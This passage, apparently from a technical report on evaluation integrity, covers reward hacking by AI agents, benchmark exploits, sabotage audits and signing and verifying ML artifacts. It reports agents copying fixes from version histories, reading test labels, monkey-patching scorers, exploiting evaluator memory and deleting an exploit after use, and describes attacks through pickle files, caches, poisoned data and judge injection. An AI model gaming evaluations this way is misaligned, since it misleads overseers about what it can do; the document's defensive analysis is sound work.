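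Even if the log was complete, the result may reflect the agents tested more than the risk. Other evaluators have caught more capable agents looking for answers. NIST reports that the company Scale AI found models using internet search to look up answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, agents searched the project's version history for later states of the code.

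### Drift, false alarms and running time

The detectors never flagged an inactive agent for tampering or leakage. For each regime and model, there were 0 false alarms in 120 episodes, which is again consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

This was an easy test, though, because an inactive agent never edits the evaluation script. Its episodes can't show what happens when an honest agent does. The agent in the earlier example, which edits the script to skip long reviews and fix a crash, would cause a hash mismatch and so give the detectors the same evidence as deliberate tampering. Testing for such false alarms would require control agents that make legitimate edits.

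Metric drift occurred in 7 of 120 control episodes with TinyLlama (5.8%) and 4 of 120 with Qwen (3.3%). The difference is small enough to be chance, and the choice of model presumably doesn't matter when the agent makes no changes. A detector that treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly flagged 11 of these 240 episodes, which is good evidence for the rule that a mismatch alone is inconclusive.

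All of the drift occurred in the mutable regime. Where the evaluator was locked, trusted code computed the score, which probably made mismatches rare. The lack of drift in the regime that only denied access to the test data is harder to explain, because agents could edit the evaluator just as freely there. If drift had been equally likely in these two regimes, the chance of all 11 cases falling in the mutable one would be 1 in 2,048. Something other than randomness in training may have contributed, so a team that copies this setup should measure its own drift before choosing a tolerance.

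The protections also made episodes longer. With inactive agents, using both protections increased the median episode length by about 2%. With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator increased it by 25–31%, depending on the model, whether or not access to the test data was also denied. Denying access alone added much less time.

Atinafu and Cohen attribute the overhead to the integrity checks and the trusted computation of the score. That doesn't obviously explain why it was so much higher with ordinary agents. One possibility is that some edits to the script made evaluation faster, for example by skipping part of it. Locking the script would then restore the full evaluation time, which the comparison would count as overhead. Even 31% is a small overhead for a team that would otherwise have to rerun experiments because it couldn't trust the scores. The percentage would also be lower where training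 takes days and evaluation takes minutes.

### Shortcuts behind a read-only evaluator

An agent that can't edit the evaluator may still use the data to get a misleading score. Prasad and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with seven much stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The evaluator was read-only. The agents had a training set and a public test set, and their goal was to get the best score on the public set. The researchers also kept a held-out set that the agents never saw.

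Each task contained a planted shortcut that worked on the public set only. In the first, every row had 50 numeric features and an identifier for its source, such as a particular user or device. The value to predict was

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

where βᵀx is a weighted sum of the features x, and bₑ is an offset specific to source e. An agent can learn the weights β honestly, and they will work for any source. The offset has nothing to do with the features, but the agent can recover it by averaging the known values for the same source in the training set. This gives excellent predictions on the public test set, which contains the same sources, and doesn't help on the held-out set, where all the sources are new.

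The second task had no identifiers, but each row in the public test set had near-copies in the training set with exactly the same value to predict, so an agent could copy the answer. In the third task, the labels were random, so no model could reliably do better than 50% without cheating. The right response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

Two language models, given the held-out scores, classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking (raising the score in a way that doesn't carry over to new data). The rate was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. Among the agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs contained no logged experiment. In the runs with one, its rate was 46.8%.

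Whether all of this is cheating is debatable. In half of the runs, the researchers told the agents to optimize the public score and did not mention validity. Using a source's past values is also reasonable if the same users or devices will appear again, as when a shop predicts spending by its existing customers. In the other half, the researchers added a rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, which makes the agents' behavior in those runs harder to defend. The rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% under the rule. Most of the fall came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used the shortcuts somewhat more often.

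In the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents seemed aware of the problem at least 88% of the time. Having the agents assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate of reward hacking, which was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it.

Atinafu and Cohen found no leakage among their agents, but the third task indicates that stronger agents do read test labels when they can. The agents in this experiment could open the public test set's answers but were told to use them only through the evaluator. On the coin-flip task, they frequently read those answers and used them to compare candidate models. The judges didn't count this unless it shaped the final solution, but an access log like Atinafu and Cohen's might well have recorded it as leakage.

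The held-out set exposed these shortcuts, but recomputing the score on the public test set would not have exposed any of them, because the reported figures were accurate for that set. On the two tasks with numeric predictions, the median difference in error between the public and held-out sets was 1.005 for runs classified as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. This gap shows the size of the effect, but it doesn't independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because they had seen the held-out scores.

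### Attacks that the experiment left out

Atinafu and Cohen list several attacks that their regimes don't cover, including poisoned examples in the training data, attacks through caches and serialized files, changes to a metric that preserve the script's hash, and escapes through the operating system. For future work, they propose also checking the integrity of configuration files, saved models and the software environment. They tested three tasks and two language models with a patch-based interface, and they caution against reading the ordinary agents' behavior as a general law.

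The three detectors would classify an episode as honest if an intruder flipped 1,000 labels in the tokenized cache, as in an earlier example. The evaluation script's hash would stay the same, training would read no test reviews, and the two metrics would agree.

A locked evaluator still has to open the model file that the agent produced. If that file is a pickle and the loader is unrestricted, code in the file can run inside the evaluation process after the hash check has passed.

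Replaying an old score from a cache would at least produce a mismatch. But the script's hash and the access log would both be clean, so the benchmark's rule would class the episode as inconclusive, like a case of drift. The same would happen with a silent evaluator perturbation, such as an altered scoring library, as long as the reference metric didn't use the same library. If it did, both metrics would give the same wrong number. A team can reduce the ambiguity by checking the size of the mismatch. In the earlier replay example the gap was 6.6 points, so at least 66 of the 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong, far more than a few borderline cases would explain.

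## Changes to an evaluation that leave its script intact

Even when a hash confirms that nobody has edited an evaluation script, its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. One possible cause is a silent evaluator perturbation, a kind of change outside the main script that Atinafu and Cohen mention only as a subject for future work. Someone may make the change on purpose, or a routine software update may introduce it.

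The score depends on much more than the script:

s = E(c, D, L, θ, m, J)

Here c is the script, D the test reviews and their labels, L the libraries that the script imports, θ the settings, m the model file, and J any judge model together with its prompt. A script hash covers only c, so it stays the same whatever happens to the other five. (Replaying an old score from a cache also leaves the script intact, but then the evaluation doesn't run at all.)

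### 60 missing answers

Suppose the sentiment classifier labels 820 of the 1,000 test reviews correctly and 120 incorrectly, and runs out of time on the other 60 without returning an answer. A setting in a separate file controls how the script treats missing answers. Accuracy is 820/1,000, or 82.0%, if the script counts them as wrong, and 820/940, or 87.2%, if it excludes them.

Both calculations are valid. The first gives the chance that a review gets the right label, and the second gives the chance that a label the classifier produces is right. The mistake is to compare a score from one with a score from the other. A rival model that labels all 1,000 reviews and gets 850 right scores 85.0% under both calculations, so it beats the classifier under the first and loses to it under the second.

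Dropping missing answers divides the accuracy by 1 − q, where q is the share of answers that are missing. It also favors models that answer less often. If the classifier returned nothing for the 120 reviews it now gets wrong, its score would be 820/820, or 100%.

The list of answers is the only remaining evidence. A reported accuracy of 87.2% on 1,000 reviews implies 872 right answers, but the list contains 820.

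### Test items, libraries, settings and judges

The script opens the test file by name. If someone replaces 30 reviews that the classifier gets wrong with 30 easy ones, accuracy rises from 82.0% to 85.0% and the script's hash stays the same. The test file's hash does change, and comparing the file with an older copy shows which reviews are new. Recomputing the score reveals the change only if it uses the older copy, because the altered file will give 85.0% every time.

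Many evaluation scripts do little more than call an accuracy function from a library. A new version of the library might accept "Positive" where it used to require "positive", and a model that mixes the two would gain several points even though the line that imports the function hasn't changed. The team can detect a new version by comparing the installed library files with hashes it recorded earlier. That check misses the change if other code replaced the function only in the running program's memory, because the files on disk still match. The team can detect both kinds of change by rescoring the saved answers with a few lines of new code that don't use the library.

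Settings can leave less evidence. If a setting comes from a command-line option or an environment variable rather than a file, there is nothing to hash afterwards unless the run recorded its value. A setting that nobody changed can also be a weakness. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's test kept a public default seed, with which the agents could compute flags that an unmodified scorer would apparently have accepted.

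Judge models grade answers that ordinary code can't easily compare, such as a written explanation of each label. The script sends the explanation to the judge with a grading prompt and records the verdict. More explanations can pass if someone adds "accept partly correct explanations" to a prompt stored in another file, or if the provider replaces the model behind the same name. Text in the answer itself, such as an injected instruction, may also sway the judge. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this among eight classes of flaw in agent benchmarks.

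*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes language-model judges as inconsistent and prone to giving undeserved credit. A team can keep 100 human-graded explanations and run the judge on them before each evaluation. If the judge passes 70 of them in May and 78 in June, the judge or its prompt has probably changed, unless its verdicts normally vary that much between runs.

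Matching records for every component still wouldn't show what the score means. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a monitoring layer for agent benchmarks, points out that a run can respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success, so evidence about the infrastructure can't establish that an agent did the task. If the team's official rule has always been to drop missing answers, every hash will match even though the score of 87.2% leaves those answers out.

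### A trusted scorer that opens an untrusted model file

Evaluator locking computes the score with clean code, but in the benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, that code computes the reference metric from the model file that the agent's own training run produced.

If the file is a pickle and the loader is unrestricted, any code in the file runs inside the scoring process. That code could read the test labels, replace a scoring function in memory, or change the total before the script writes it out. The script on disk doesn't change, so a second hash check after the run would also pass.

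The script's hash identifies the program as it started, but the program may have changed before it produced the metric. Comparing the reported metric with the reference metric doesn't help if both scorers opened the same file, because both could give the same false figure.

Wang and colleagues call the general class "remote code execution into the evaluator". It arises whenever an evaluator runs or unsafely interprets data that the agent controls. It can affect a scorer on another machine because the agent's submission carries the code there. They found it the most critical of their eight classes and the main flaw in two of the ten benchmarks they audited.

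The scorer avoids the problem if it never opens the model file. A separate process, with no access to the labels or the scoring code, can load the model and write 1,000 answers as plain text. The scorer then reads only that text. A malicious model file can still control the answers, but it can't use the labels to pick ones that would raise the score.

### Sakana AI's fast kernels

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, presented the AI CUDA Engineer. This language-model system rewrites PyTorch operations as CUDA kernels, which run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and then searches for faster versions. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

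The natural score for a kernel is the old running time divided by the new one, provided the output is correct. Without that condition, a kernel could score very well by skipping most of the work. Outside analysts couldn't verify Sakana's speed-ups, and according to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found out why. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

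Sakana's statement doesn't mention an edited script. Most likely, the script was intact but the program under test could interfere with the check while both were running. The remaining evidence was the kernels, which anyone could run on new inputs in a separate process to see whether the output was right. Sakana said that it had since made its evaluation more robust, and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

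### METR's cases and the Reward Hacking Benchmark

METR reported in June 2025 that frontier models were gaming its tests of software development and AI research. NIST quotes METR's description of models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code", by getting hold of an existing answer, or through other loopholes. Of these methods, only modifying the tests or scoring code would normally change a script's hash.

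Wang and colleagues cite METR for two more specific techniques. Monkey-patching replaces a function in a running program without changing the program's file. Stack introspection reads values from the code that called the agent's program. METR's cases include both edited and intact scripts. People often quote this work's finding that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the score in about 30% of runs. That figure applies only to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

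The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* of May 2026 scored whether an agent's answer was right separately from how the agent got it. The multi-step tasks involved building data pipelines, analyzing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputed each result, while fixed rules searched the logs for six classes of exploit. A run could count as both correct and exploitative. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three borderline false alarms and no missed exploits.

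The six classes are leaked answers, tampering, skipped steps, weak output parsing, answers fitted to the visible checks, and attempts to disrupt the evaluation. Tampering includes changes to imported functions and settings as well as edits to scoring scripts, so its count doesn't show how many scripts stayed intact. The two most common classes, skipped steps (31% of exploits) and leaked answers (24%), don't require any change to the scorer. In one run, an agent submitted invented metrics and an empty model file to a checker that never opened the model, and a hash of that checker would still have matched.

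The hardened version used simple protections to cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents still completed about 83% of the tasks. It protected the files used for scoring, required strict output formats, verified individual steps, randomized intermediate results and limited which files the agent could read. Protecting the scoring files was the most effective single measure, followed by limiting file access, but each alone achieved less than half of the reduction.

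When tasks were made harder to solve honestly but the shortcuts stayed the same, no model's exploit rate fell. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small percentages rest on only a few events, since each model attempted 40 instances in the main test. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several versions old.

### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without solving them

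A low exploit rate may only mean that agents don't look for shortcuts. To measure how many shortcuts exist, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a coding agent that studies how a benchmark computes its score, looks for flaws and writes a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program could use only information and actions available to a model under test. It had to start each benchmark through its official entry point and could alter nothing beforehand, so the official scoring script was intact when each run began.

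BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it could pass fewer than 90% of the tasks. It reported 219 flaws, but many affected only one task each. The high scores came from a few design faults that exposed almost every task. Most often, the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, or the evaluator accepted results that the agent could influence.

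SWE-bench Verified restores its official test files before scoring, so an agent gains nothing by changing them. But it runs the tests in a container that still holds other files from the agent, and those can affect the recorded results. MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning engineering tasks, is the closest of the ten benchmarks to the work in this kind of workspace. Its main faults were answers that the agent could reach and gaps in the scoring logic.

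Repairs helped only where the benchmark's design was sound. After one round of fixes, almost none of the original exploits worked. BenchJack then audited the repaired benchmarks and found new exploits. The share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Three rounds of fixes brought the share below 10% in those four and to zero in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though zero means only that BenchJack, running on Claude Code, found no more exploits. A benchmark that runs the agent and the evaluator in the same process would need a different design.

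BenchJack was meant to cheat, so its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. It reports evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of the tasks on AutoLab. In paired comparisons, shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. If scores run from 0 to 1, the upper figure means that the whole score came from the shortcut. The two percentages are much higher than the rates in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but they cover only two of the 15 benchmarks, and one counts runs while the other counts tasks.

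An evaluator can also work as designed and still report an inflated score. According to Wang and colleagues, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%. The copied fixes pass the tests, so recomputing the score with a clean evaluator gives 81.4% again. The copying is visible only in the record of the commands the model ran.

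### What auditors find in altered research

Reading that record is slow, and auditors don't catch much even when they have it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested this in November 2026. A human researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that aimed to reach a wrong main conclusion. The sabotage could be anywhere in a project, from the design of the experiment to the final report, so this was a broader task than checking an evaluator. (Auditing Sabotage Bench, a related benchmark, covers machine-learning code alone.)

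The auditors were 25 people with varying experience of machine learning. For each project they received the report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands, along with two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They had 90 minutes of working time and could use AI assistants, rerun the code and run their own experiments. They knew that, on average, half of the projects were sabotaged.

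In 104 audits, human auditors barely did better than chance. The median auditor put the probability of sabotage at 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.50 expected by chance. The sabotaged projects contained 33 alterations. When auditors encountered one, they identified it fully 17% of the time and partly 9%. For 16 of the 33, no auditor made even a partial identification.

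Auditors who found one problem sometimes missed others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a major alteration and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed the two other major alterations.

The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, although the AI auditors couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the alterations. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.74, but identified fewer. Because there were only ten experiments, the 95% intervals for the gaps between these models and the human auditors still include zero. Humans and models also found different alterations, but 13 of the 33 were not fully identified by any human or model.

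These rates would be hard to use in practice, where presumably far fewer than half of projects are sabotaged. At a threshold of 54%, the human auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 projects were sabotaged, they would flag about 5 sabotaged projects and 307 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of their flags would be correct.

The study's only saboteur already knew the honest result of each experiment. A real attacker may not know this, and Shenoy and colleagues found that researchers often failed to predict the results of experiments. Checking an evaluator may also be easier than checking a whole project, because a team can recompute a score and compare it with a number but has no reference to check a research conclusion against.

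### Honest defects in SWE-bench Pro

Auditors have trouble partly because honest work contains so many errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test in which models add features to real software. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

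An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any defects in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

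Some defects lower scores and others raise them. A model can fail with a good solution because the tests require details that the task never mentioned, or because the task description omits or contradicts what the tests require. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found these overly lenient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review found them in 4.1%.

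The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, and copying would explain others, because a copy of the original fix passes even an unreasonably strict test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Neither the benchmark's accidental defects nor the copying required a change to the scoring script.

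### Why an altered score doesn't show intent

An evaluation could score 87.2% instead of the expected 82.0% because of a library's default setting, because an engineer blamed the timeouts on the server and changed the setting, or because an agent tried both settings and kept the higher score. The script, its hash and the score are the same in all three cases.

A log in which the agent runs the evaluation both ways, keeps the better figure and doesn't mention the other would be fairly good evidence that the change was deliberate. An attempt to hide the change would be stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues mention a case, documented by Anthropic, in which a model deleted its exploit after running it.

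An agent's written reasoning is of limited help in detecting exploits. Among the exploits for which the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* had access to the reasoning, 28% came with no explicit rationale. In the other 72%, agents typically described the shortcut as a practical way to save time.

NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and that some leading models cheated on most of them. Any pass on such a task is invalid, but it doesn't prove that the model understood this. NIST doesn't try to settle whether it did, and judges a measurement's validity only by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent.

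The direction of the errors is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because teams tend to investigate disappointing scores and accept good ones. They find and fix the accidents that lower the score, and the ones that raise it stay in place. If accidents were equally likely to raise or lower a score, five in a row that raised it would have a probability of about 3%, but this selection makes such a run more likely among the errors that remain.

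## Detecting corrupted artifacts in an automated pipeline

A team can detect many of these corruptions without knowing whether they were deliberate. Before a pipeline step uses an artifact, a program compares it with something the attacker couldn't have changed, and stops the run if the two differ. The sentiment classifier's pipeline has four places for such a check.

| Hand-over | What the program compares | Who holds the trusted copy | Attack it catches | Attack that passes |
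|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews to tokenization | The files' hashes with a signed list | The engineer who cleaned the data | Someone edits reviews after the engineer signs | Planted reviews were already in the file |
| Tokenized copy to training | The cached copy with one rebuilt from recorded inputs | A build service that doesn't use the shared cache | An intruder flips labels in the cache | Both builds use the same altered tokenizer |
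| Model file to scorer | The model's files with a signed list | The training service, which keeps the signing key | Someone swaps the model after training | The classifier learned a backdoor in training |
| Answers to score | The reported score with one recomputed from the saved answers | A scoring machine that the agent can't write to | The evaluator drops missing answers | The classifier trained on the test reviews |

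Each check is only as reliable as the protection of its trusted copy, so the agent's workspace should contain public keys but no signing keys.

### A signed manifest for the reviews

A manifest is a list of files with a hash for each. After cleaning the 50,000 reviews, the engineer hashes the reviews file, the test file and the settings, and signs the manifest with a private key that never enters the workspace. The tokenization job verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest.

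The job should also reject files that aren't on the list. If it reads every file in a directory, someone could add a second file of reviews, and all the listed hashes would still match.

The main official guidance on detecting corrupted artifacts is *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organizations sign the original dataset, that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that the database keep an append-only record of changes. A training run should check the database's certificate when it opens the data, and abort if the check fails. Aborting is essential in an automated pipeline because nobody may read a logged warning until long after training has finished.

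The manifest doesn't reveal the 500 planted complaints if they were already in the reviews file when the engineer signed it. Finding them requires examining the reviews themselves.

### How many items to read

If m of N items are bad and a reader checks k of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is about

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

If an attacker has changed m of the N places in a file, a random spot check has to cover about 3N/m places to have a 95% chance of finding a change. Liu and Tsai (2026) use this result in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* to argue against spot checks of model files. The fewer places an attacker changes, the more of the file has to be checked.

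| Bad items | Items checked | Chance of including at least one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flipped labels among 50,000 | 150 | 95% | 150 |
| 500 planted reviews among 50,000 | 150 | 78% | 300 |
| 10 flipped labels among 50,000 | 150 | 3% | 13,000 |
| 250 poisoned documents among 10 million | 10,000 | 22% | 120,000 |
| 250 poisoned documents among 155 million | 10,000 | 1.6% | 1.8 million |

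The last row roughly matches the 13B model's corpus in the 250-document experiment, if the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

These figures hold only if the reader recognizes every bad item. That is a reasonable assumption for the flipped labels, because a program can compare each one with the label in the original reviews file, but a web document has no original to compare with. If a reader recognizes a bad document only half the time, the 22% falls to 12%. Gibberish after a trigger phrase is easy to notice, but much of the more recent poison was ordinary prose. The outlier tests and judge models covered earlier can check far more documents than a person can, though they also miss most of the subtler poison.

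### Rebuilding the tokenized copy

For the tokenized reviews, comparing the full copy is better than comparing a sample. If a separate service rebuilds the copy from the signed reviews file, as in the earlier cache example, even one flipped label changes the hash. This requires running tokenization twice.

The service has to know exactly what went into the original build. Build records, called provenance attestations, are often written in the in-toto format, and the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework specifies which claims they should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and the hashes of the dependencies. For the tokenized copy, the dependencies would include the reviews file and the tokenizer.

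SLSA also grades how much a team can trust the service that writes the record. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing key. It must also prevent one build from putting a false entry into a cache that another build uses.

SLSA (2026) used the TanStack attack to explain why the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 matters. The 84 malicious packages had valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described these as Level 3, but npm's built-in attestations meet only Level 2. The attacker reached the release workflow through a shared cache, a route that a Level 3 service would have blocked. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own,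 so they have to trust whoever controls the shared one.

A policy that accepted only packages from TanStack's usual workflow would have let the malicious packages through, because they came from that workflow. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by a failed workflow run would have caught them within minutes. An independent rebuild would have produced different packages from the published ones, because it wouldn't have used the poisoned cache.

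Teams can rarely reproduce the model files that people download. Many users run a quantized model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Whoever quantizes the model is often not the developer who trained and signed the original. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough about the build for an outsider to reproduce the file bit for bit from the record alone. By comparison, volunteers can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution.

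Missing information was the main obstacle to reproducing the files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that published their other inputs. With only the published details, they couldn't reproduce the most common type of file. After working out a compiler setting and the number of bits used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on ordinary PC processors. A different compiler option made the output identical on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

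When legitimate rebuilds of a model differ, an attacker can more easily hide changes among the differences. On a 1.5B model, Liu and Tsai found that normal variation between machines could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes to the weights, and that a few well-chosen changes were enough to alter an answer. They edited the weights for a single word so slightly that none of their statistical tests detected the change, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact rebuild would have exposed the edit, but it would also have reproduced any backdoor in the original weights.

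### Signing the trained model

The training service signs the finished classifier, and the scorer verifies the signature before opening the files. The usual format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the model and includes one digital signature over the whole list. The list can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

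Signers can use an ordinary key or certificate, or Sigstore, which doesn't require a long-lived key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore works. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub workflow, and receives a short-lived certificate from the Fulcio service. After the signer signs, the signature is recorded in Rekor, a public log. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

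The verifier also has to specify whose signature to accept. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own identity, so a scorer that accepted any valid signature would accept an attacker's model. For the classifier, the scorer should accept only signatures from the team's training workflow.

Signing only the weights leaves the other files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) describes an attack through the templates that arrange a prompt around the user's message, and reports that people often change these templates after someone has signed the weights. Signing the complete release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs.

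Large publishers have started to sign their models. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification to sign each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalog. IBM signs its Granite models, though it still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it.

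Fewer users seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) describes verification of downloaded models as still manual. It mentions one exception, a tool in a Red Hat product that verifies a model's signature before the model starts on a Kubernetes cluster. Signing a model doesn't protect users from an attacker who swaps it if nobody verifies the signature.

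Even if every signature were checked, a signed artifact could still have been bad when it was signed, which is the main limit of signatures. If the training service trains a classifier on the 500 planted complaints and signs it, the valid signature proves only that the files came from that service and haven't changed since. If a team signs artifacts automatically without inspecting them first, signing only makes it easier to trace a bad one to its source later.

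### Recomputing the score

The scorer should run on a separate machine that the agent can't change. It should read only the classifier's saved answers, never the model file, and compare them with its own copy of the 1,000 labels. In the missing-answers example, this gives a score of 82.0%, while the workspace reports 87.2%.

Both figures come from the same answers to the same reviews, so chance can't explain the 5.2-point gap between them. The two calculations must have used different rules or different labels, and even a 0.1-point gap would show this. If the scorer ran the classifier again instead of using the saved answers, the score could drift between runs, making a 0.1-point gap less conclusive.

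Recomputing the score on the same reviews won't reveal leakage. To catch that, the team can score the classifier on 1,000 fresh reviews, but then it has to allow for chance. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of reviews. For 87.2% and 82.0% on 1,000 reviews each, this is about 1.6 points. The gap is more than three times that, so chance would produce one as large less than once in 500 comparisons. A classifier that had memorized the test reviews would fall from 99.0% to about 88%, which is ten standard errors.

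Smaller effects are much harder to detect this way. The flipped brand labels lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, from 88.0% to 86.2%. With 1,000 reviews in each set, that difference is only 1.2 standard errors. The team would need about 2,800 reviews in each set to reach two standard errors. The fresh reviews must also be about as difficult as the old ones, because a harder set would lower even a sound classifier's score.

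### Known answers and repeat runs

A known-answer test checks the evaluator. Before each real evaluation, the team runs the evaluator on a file of answers whose correct score is already known. If the file has 820 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 60 missing, the score should be 82.0%. A score of 87.2% means the evaluator is now leaving missing answers out of the total, because of a change to a setting, a library or the script.

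The test file has to include awkward cases, such as missing answers, "Positive" with a capital letter, and reviews long enough to cause a crash. A file with 1,000 correct answers would score 100% under either rule for missing answers, so it can't be used to tell which rule the evaluator applies. An agent that can read the test file could make the evaluator treat it specially, so the team should keep the expected scores outside the workspace and run the test under an ordinary file name.

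The same idea works for backdoor searches. The team can train a small classifier with a trigger it chose and check whether its search finds that trigger. If the search misses it, a clean result for the real classifier is very weak evidence that it has no backdoor. Finding the trigger shows only that the search can find triggers of that kind.

Repeated training runs show how much a score varies by chance. Suppose the team trains the classifier five times from the original reviews, without any cache, and gets 87.6%, 87.9%, 88.0%, 88.1% and 88.4% on the same test reviews. The mean is 88.0% and the standard deviation is about 0.3 points.

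If a classifier trained from the suspect cache scores 86.2%, it is about six standard deviations below the mean of the five clean runs. The same 1.8-point drop was undetectable on fresh reviews, but here every run is tested on the same 1,000 reviews, so differences between sets of reviews don't add noise. If the five clean scores had varied by a whole point, the drop would not have stood out. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and they all share any poison in the original file. For a large language model, five full training runs would usually be too expensive.

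### Proving what a model was trained on

Signatures on a dataset and a model don't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way yet to bind attestations for training data to the resulting model. This matters most when a team buys a model from a developer it doesn't fully trust.

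Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a method that costs much less than repeating the whole run. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and the checkpoints from throughout training. The verifier retrains a few stretches between checkpoints and measures the error

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's. The error is the distance between the two results as a share of the distance that training moved the weights. Hardware noise causes some error, so the verifier needs a tolerance.

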